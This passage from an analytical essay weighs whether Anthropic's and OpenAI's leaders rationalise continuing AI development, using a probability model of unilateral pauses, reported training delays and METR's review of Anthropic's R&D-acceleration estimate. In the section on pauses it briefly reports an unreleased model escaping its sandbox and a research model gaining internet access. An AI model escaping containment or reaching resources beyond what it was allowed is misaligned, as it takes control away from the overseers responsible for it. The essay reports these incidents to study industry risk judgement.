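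Karpf also says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since he wants the law to require testing that the company already does. Some of Amodei's later positions are less convenient for Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should leave states free to impose stricter rules in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

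Mowshowitz's own objection is that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. The rest of the case depends on this assumption. If even the most careful company would probably lose control of a superintelligence, getting its rivals to copy its safety practices would achieve little, and its presence in the race would encourage them to go faster.

### What would make the argument sound

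Suppose Anthropic's leaders put the chance of a catastrophe at 12 per cent if the company keeps developing more capable models. If it stops and other companies continue, the leaders think the chance is 14 per cent, because those companies are less careful. If the others stop too, they put it at 6 per cent. If the others follow with probability *s*, stopping leaves a (14 − 8*s*) per cent chance of catastrophe. To minimise the danger, Anthropic should continue only if *s* is below a quarter.

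| Probability that others follow | Catastrophe if Anthropic stops, with careless rivals (14%) | Catastrophe if Anthropic stops, with slightly better rivals (13%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.2 | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.4 | 10.8% | 10.2% |

Doubling every estimate of the danger would leave the threshold at a quarter. Anthropic's leaders could therefore judge the overall danger correctly and still make the wrong decision, because the decision depends on how much worse the rivals are and how likely they are to follow. A small change in an estimate can also reverse the decision. When *s* is 0.2, the leaders should continue if they think their rivals' figure is 14 per cent and stop if they think it is 13. Shifts of opinion as small as those in the essay experiments could therefore change the decision here, though they would rarely have done so in the earlier example of a hazardous product.

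A commenter in *When AI builds itself*, a forum discussion of an Anthropic article, defends the company in a similar way. The commenter argues that Anthropic's leaders need only believe that they have better alignment methods than their competitors and care more about using them, and thinks they have good reason to believe this. The discussion also includes a less charitable explanation, that Anthropic is racing because it has come closer to money and power.

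A forum post, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, argues that Anthropic's reasoning ignores many of the effects a unilateral pause could have. In the example, a pause that shamed other companies into slowing down would raise *s*, and one that persuaded governments to regulate them would lower the 14 per cent. There is some reason to think rivals would respond, since the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed Amodei's September essay, and Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But a company gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown for everyone than by following a competitor that has stopped, because it could otherwise take that competitor's customers.

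Whether Amodei's argument is a rationalisation depends partly on when he adopted it. He says it led to the founding of Anthropic, in which case the company's later spending did not cause him to adopt it. But he had worked in AI since 2014, so the argument might still have justified a career he had already chosen. He was also describing his reasons many years afterwards.

Knowing what staff at other companies believe would also help. If people at three companies each think their own employer is the most careful, at least two of the groups are wrong, though one could be right. The optimism bias Critch describes would produce this pattern.

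Someone who sincerely believed the argument should also welcome evidence that a rival was more careful than she had thought, because stopping would then be safer. If she were using the argument as an excuse, she would look for a more dangerous rival instead.

Anthropic has a mixed record of keeping the commitments it sets for itself. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 it abandoned a unilateral commitment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the experiment by Boulding and colleagues, some executives likewise ignored stopping rules they had chosen themselves. But if the argument about rivals is sound, a company might reasonably drop a promise that its competitors never matched.

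### Pauses and delays

Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was pausing its most advanced training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model the company was about to finish, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical.

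OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

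OpenAI responded to these warnings by pausing its work, fixing at least one of the problems and giving up a planned release. People who were escalating their commitment would have explained the warnings away, much as Ford's recall staff explained away the Pinto's crash tests. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI never had to decide whether to abandon its most advanced models. It also had commercial and political reasons to act. Customers do not want a model that attacks computers without permission, and The Next Web reports that the White House forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June.

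Anthropic slowed down without an incident to prompt it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Amodei, the CEO, said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

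Six weeks of Anthropic's computing and other obligations for the coming year would cost about $8bn, although the company could use the computers for other work during the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of willingness to give something up than a pause after a public embarrassment would be. The main weakness of this evidence is that outsiders have to take Amodei's word for when the training would otherwise have begun.

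On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". He thought it more realistic to expect that export controls would slow China down and that its government would limit AI for fear of losing power.

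A company that aims to stay near the front can consistently accept a short delay and refuse to stop. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. With that aim, the time available for safety work would depend on how close the nearest rival was rather than on how long the work took. But Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary, and extending it long enough to lose Anthropic's lead would be strong evidence that he meant it.

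### An outside check on Anthropic's estimate

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, which said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that version as less certain. The private version put the speed-up just below a factor of 2 and said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

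METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

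The August report looks more like a choice about how to present the result than like self-deception. People who have deceived themselves should give the same reassuring estimate in private as in public, but Anthropic's staff were more candid in private. The company was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to avoid an alarming figure, but it may also have been simplifying a complicated finding. Wishful thinking would better explain the staff's private opinion that their estimate was probably too high, though that opinion could have been sound.

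People could also honestly disagree about the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of it had several plausible interpretations. By October, most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the information that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so other researchers can't check whose interpretation was better.

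Anthropic's leaders did not respond like people defending a cherished belief. Amodei had already named the acceleration as his first concern in September, and Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models. Its staff did not play down the change either, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

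METR's work comes close to providing the comparison needed to test for self-deception, because people without the company's stake looked at much of the same evidence. They were somewhat more worried than the company about the speed of progress but agreed with it about the immediate risk. However, Karpf quotes a critic who says METR isn't independent, since Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Karpf also expects that evaluators who work inside AI companies for much lower pay than the staff will eventually apply for jobs there. If they do, they would have a stake too.

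### Who joins and who leaves

A survey that compared AI companies' staff with outside researchers would cover many more people, but its results would depend on who chooses to work at these companies. Suppose 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and another 100 put it at 20 per cent. If 60 of the first group and 20 of the second take jobs at AI companies, the average estimate is 6.5 per cent inside the companies and 14 per cent outside. The jobs would appear to have made people complacent, although nobody had changed their mind.

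A company with a reputation for safety could attract the opposite mix. If 20 of the less worried researchers and 60 of the more worried ones join it, the average estimate is 15.5 per cent inside the company and 8 per cent outside. Even if working there then lowered each employee's estimate by a quarter, to an average of about 11.6 per cent, the staff would still be more worried than outsiders. Anthropic's staff could therefore be alarmed even if commitment has made them less worried than they would otherwise be.

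When people like Coxon and Kokotajlo resign, the average level of worry among those who remain also falls. To separate these effects, researchers would have to question people before they accept or reject a job at an AI company and again a few years later, including those who have left. They would also need to ask how dangerous people think each rival company is, because justifications would be most likely to distort judgement on that question.

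### How AI differs from the earlier products

Most of the harm that worries AI developers has not happened. By the 1930s Johns-Manville had workers with scarred lungs, but AI developers are arguing about forecasts based on test results and incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. They can therefore more easily overestimate or underestimate the danger in good faith. Waiting for injuries before stopping would also be a poor rule, because the first catastrophe might kill everyone.

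AI developers would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe. In Bénabou's model, denial spreads when colleagues' mistakes threaten everyone in the group, so AI companies should be especially prone to it. Anthropic's public warnings about AI count against this, although the model also allows for groups whose members all acknowledge the danger.

AI developers are exposed to the danger themselves, but most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a researcher's resignation would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 1 in 100,000. That would reduce her own risk of death by about as much as giving up a Pinto for a year in the earlier example. But with more than eight billion people in the world, it would save over 80,000 lives on average. She could decide that the benefit to herself was not worth losing her salary, even though nearly all the harm from that decision would fall on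 others.

Her choice to stay is also weaker evidence of her beliefs than Gioia's choice to drive a Pinto was of his. Gioia could have avoided the danger by selling the car. A researcher who resigns from an AI company is still exposed to any danger from its models, and one who is terrified of them might stay in the hope of making them safer.

AI companies warn the public about their own products. Manville's executives, by contrast, tried to keep asbestosis out of the trade press, so workers could not protect themselves or demand compensation. Governments and customers can act on AI companies' warnings, even if those warnings understate the danger. The warnings may also make it easier for developers to continue, because developers who have told everyone about the danger can feel that it is now up to governments to stop them.
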